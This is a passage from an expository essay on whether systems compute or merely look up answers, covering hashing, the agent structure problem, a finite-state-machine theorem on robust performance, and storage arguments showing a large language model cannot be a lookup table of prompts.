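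A program can also *hash* its inputs, which means reducing each one to a short summary and looking up the summary. The circuit for a thousand pictures did this with twenty bits. Many inputs then share an entry, so the number of inputs no longer sets a lower limit on the size of the table. A table that stores complete outputs still needs at least one entry for each different output, but for a yes/no device that is only two entries, which is too low a limit to be useful.

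A more basic objection is that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. This is hard to dispute if there are finitely many inputs and a program handles all of them correctly. No test of outputs could then distinguish a program that "really" calculates from a compressed table.

The distinction matters when a program receives inputs that nobody has tested. If one program has learned the rule for adding a thousand 0s and another has stored the tested strings, they agree on every test but differ on the next new string. Knowing that a program isn't a table gives some reason to expect it to continue a pattern, but doesn't show which one. Knowing the particular algorithm is usually more useful for predicting behaviour.

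### Whether good performance requires an agent's structure

The same difficulty arises for systems that pursue goals. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* examines when a system that reliably steers the world towards some outcome must have a particular internal organisation. Its working idea of this organisation has three parts: a model of the world that improves with experience, a way of finding actions and predicting their results, and a representation of what the system values.

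If tables are allowed, good performance doesn't guarantee that a system has these parts, because a table could list the action that any successful system takes after each sequence of observations. The essay therefore proposes considering only systems whose descriptions are shorter than a fixed limit. With yes/no observations and one-bit actions, a limit of one mebibyte has room for a complete table of 22 steps but not 23, so it rules out complete tables for longer runs. The limit must also be high enough to allow an actual agent, or no successful system will remain.

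The hoped-for formula would take a system's description length, running time and performance and give the least amount of agent structure the system must have. As the runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal, this minimum would rise towards the amount in a full agent. The essay says this isn't yet even a conjecture, because several of the terms, including "amount of agent structure", are undefined. It also acknowledges that the idea may be false, and that some systems may perform perfectly without any such structure.

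A limit on the length of a description isn't enough to ensure that a system uses a model, prediction and values. In a maze without loops, a robot that always keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the exit. Its rule is very short and works in every such maze, but it involves none of the three. Earlier examples of short descriptions, such as weighted votes and priority lists, don't need them either. The essay therefore also requires a system to succeed in varied environments.

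A later theorem proves a much weaker result, using a series of growing finite environments instead of a limit on length. Each environment contains the previous one and adds starting situations and goals. The system is a finite-state machine that reads the goal and the history so far and then chooses an action. Its score in each environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting situations and goals.

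1. Suppose the system is a finite list of cases with one default action for everything else. Each listed case names a starting situation and a goal, so only finitely many combinations appear in the list. Together they can add no more than a fixed amount to the score.
2. For every other combination, the system always takes the default action. Its score is therefore at most a fixed amount above that of a system that does nothing else.
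3. If a system's score outgrows that of every such single-action system, it can't be a finite list with a default. At least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs.
4. A finite-state machine has only finitely many states, so it must return to an earlier state while reading a long enough input. The machine therefore has loops that lead to each of the two actions.

The two actions may share a loop, as they do in a machine that alternates between them. The theorem shows that a sufficiently robust system must treat infinitely many inputs alike in some non-trivial way, instead of listing them. This constrains the system's structure, but the parity machine has loops too. Nobody has yet shown that robust performance requires a model of the world, let alone planning or values.

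### What the size of a language model rules out

Language models respond sensibly to prompts thousands of words long, far longer than the conversations in Shieber's calculation. The files of an open-weight model are public, so we can compare their size with the number of possible prompts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion adjustable numbers. At 8 bits each, they take up about 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 160,000.

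| Tokens in the prompt | Possible prompts | Prompts per stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | far below 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^15 | about 500 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^52 | about 10^39 |

The model couldn't store even one bit for every possible prompt of three tokens. A model a thousand times larger could, but not for four tokens. If we count only typical English, at one bit of information per character, the number of possible texts exceeds the number of stored bits at about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. The model can't contain a separate answer for each ordinary prompt of even a few dozen words, so it must reuse most of what it stores across different prompts.

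The comparison doesn't rule out a great deal of memorisation. A terabyte can hold a million one-megabyte books, so a model could reproduce many passages word for word and handle new prompts another way. It could also contain many small tables and combine their results.

Some simple tables are small enough to fit in the model's storage. A table that chooses the next token from the last two has 2.6 × 10^10 rows. At 18 bits a row, it takes up about a seventeenth of that storage, and it gives an output for prompts of any length. To reject this mechanism, we have to look at the model's behaviour as well as its size. The table would continue two stories in the same way whenever they ended with the same two tokens. A language model can use a name from the first sentence of a story many paragraphs later, and changing the name in that sentence changes the continuation.
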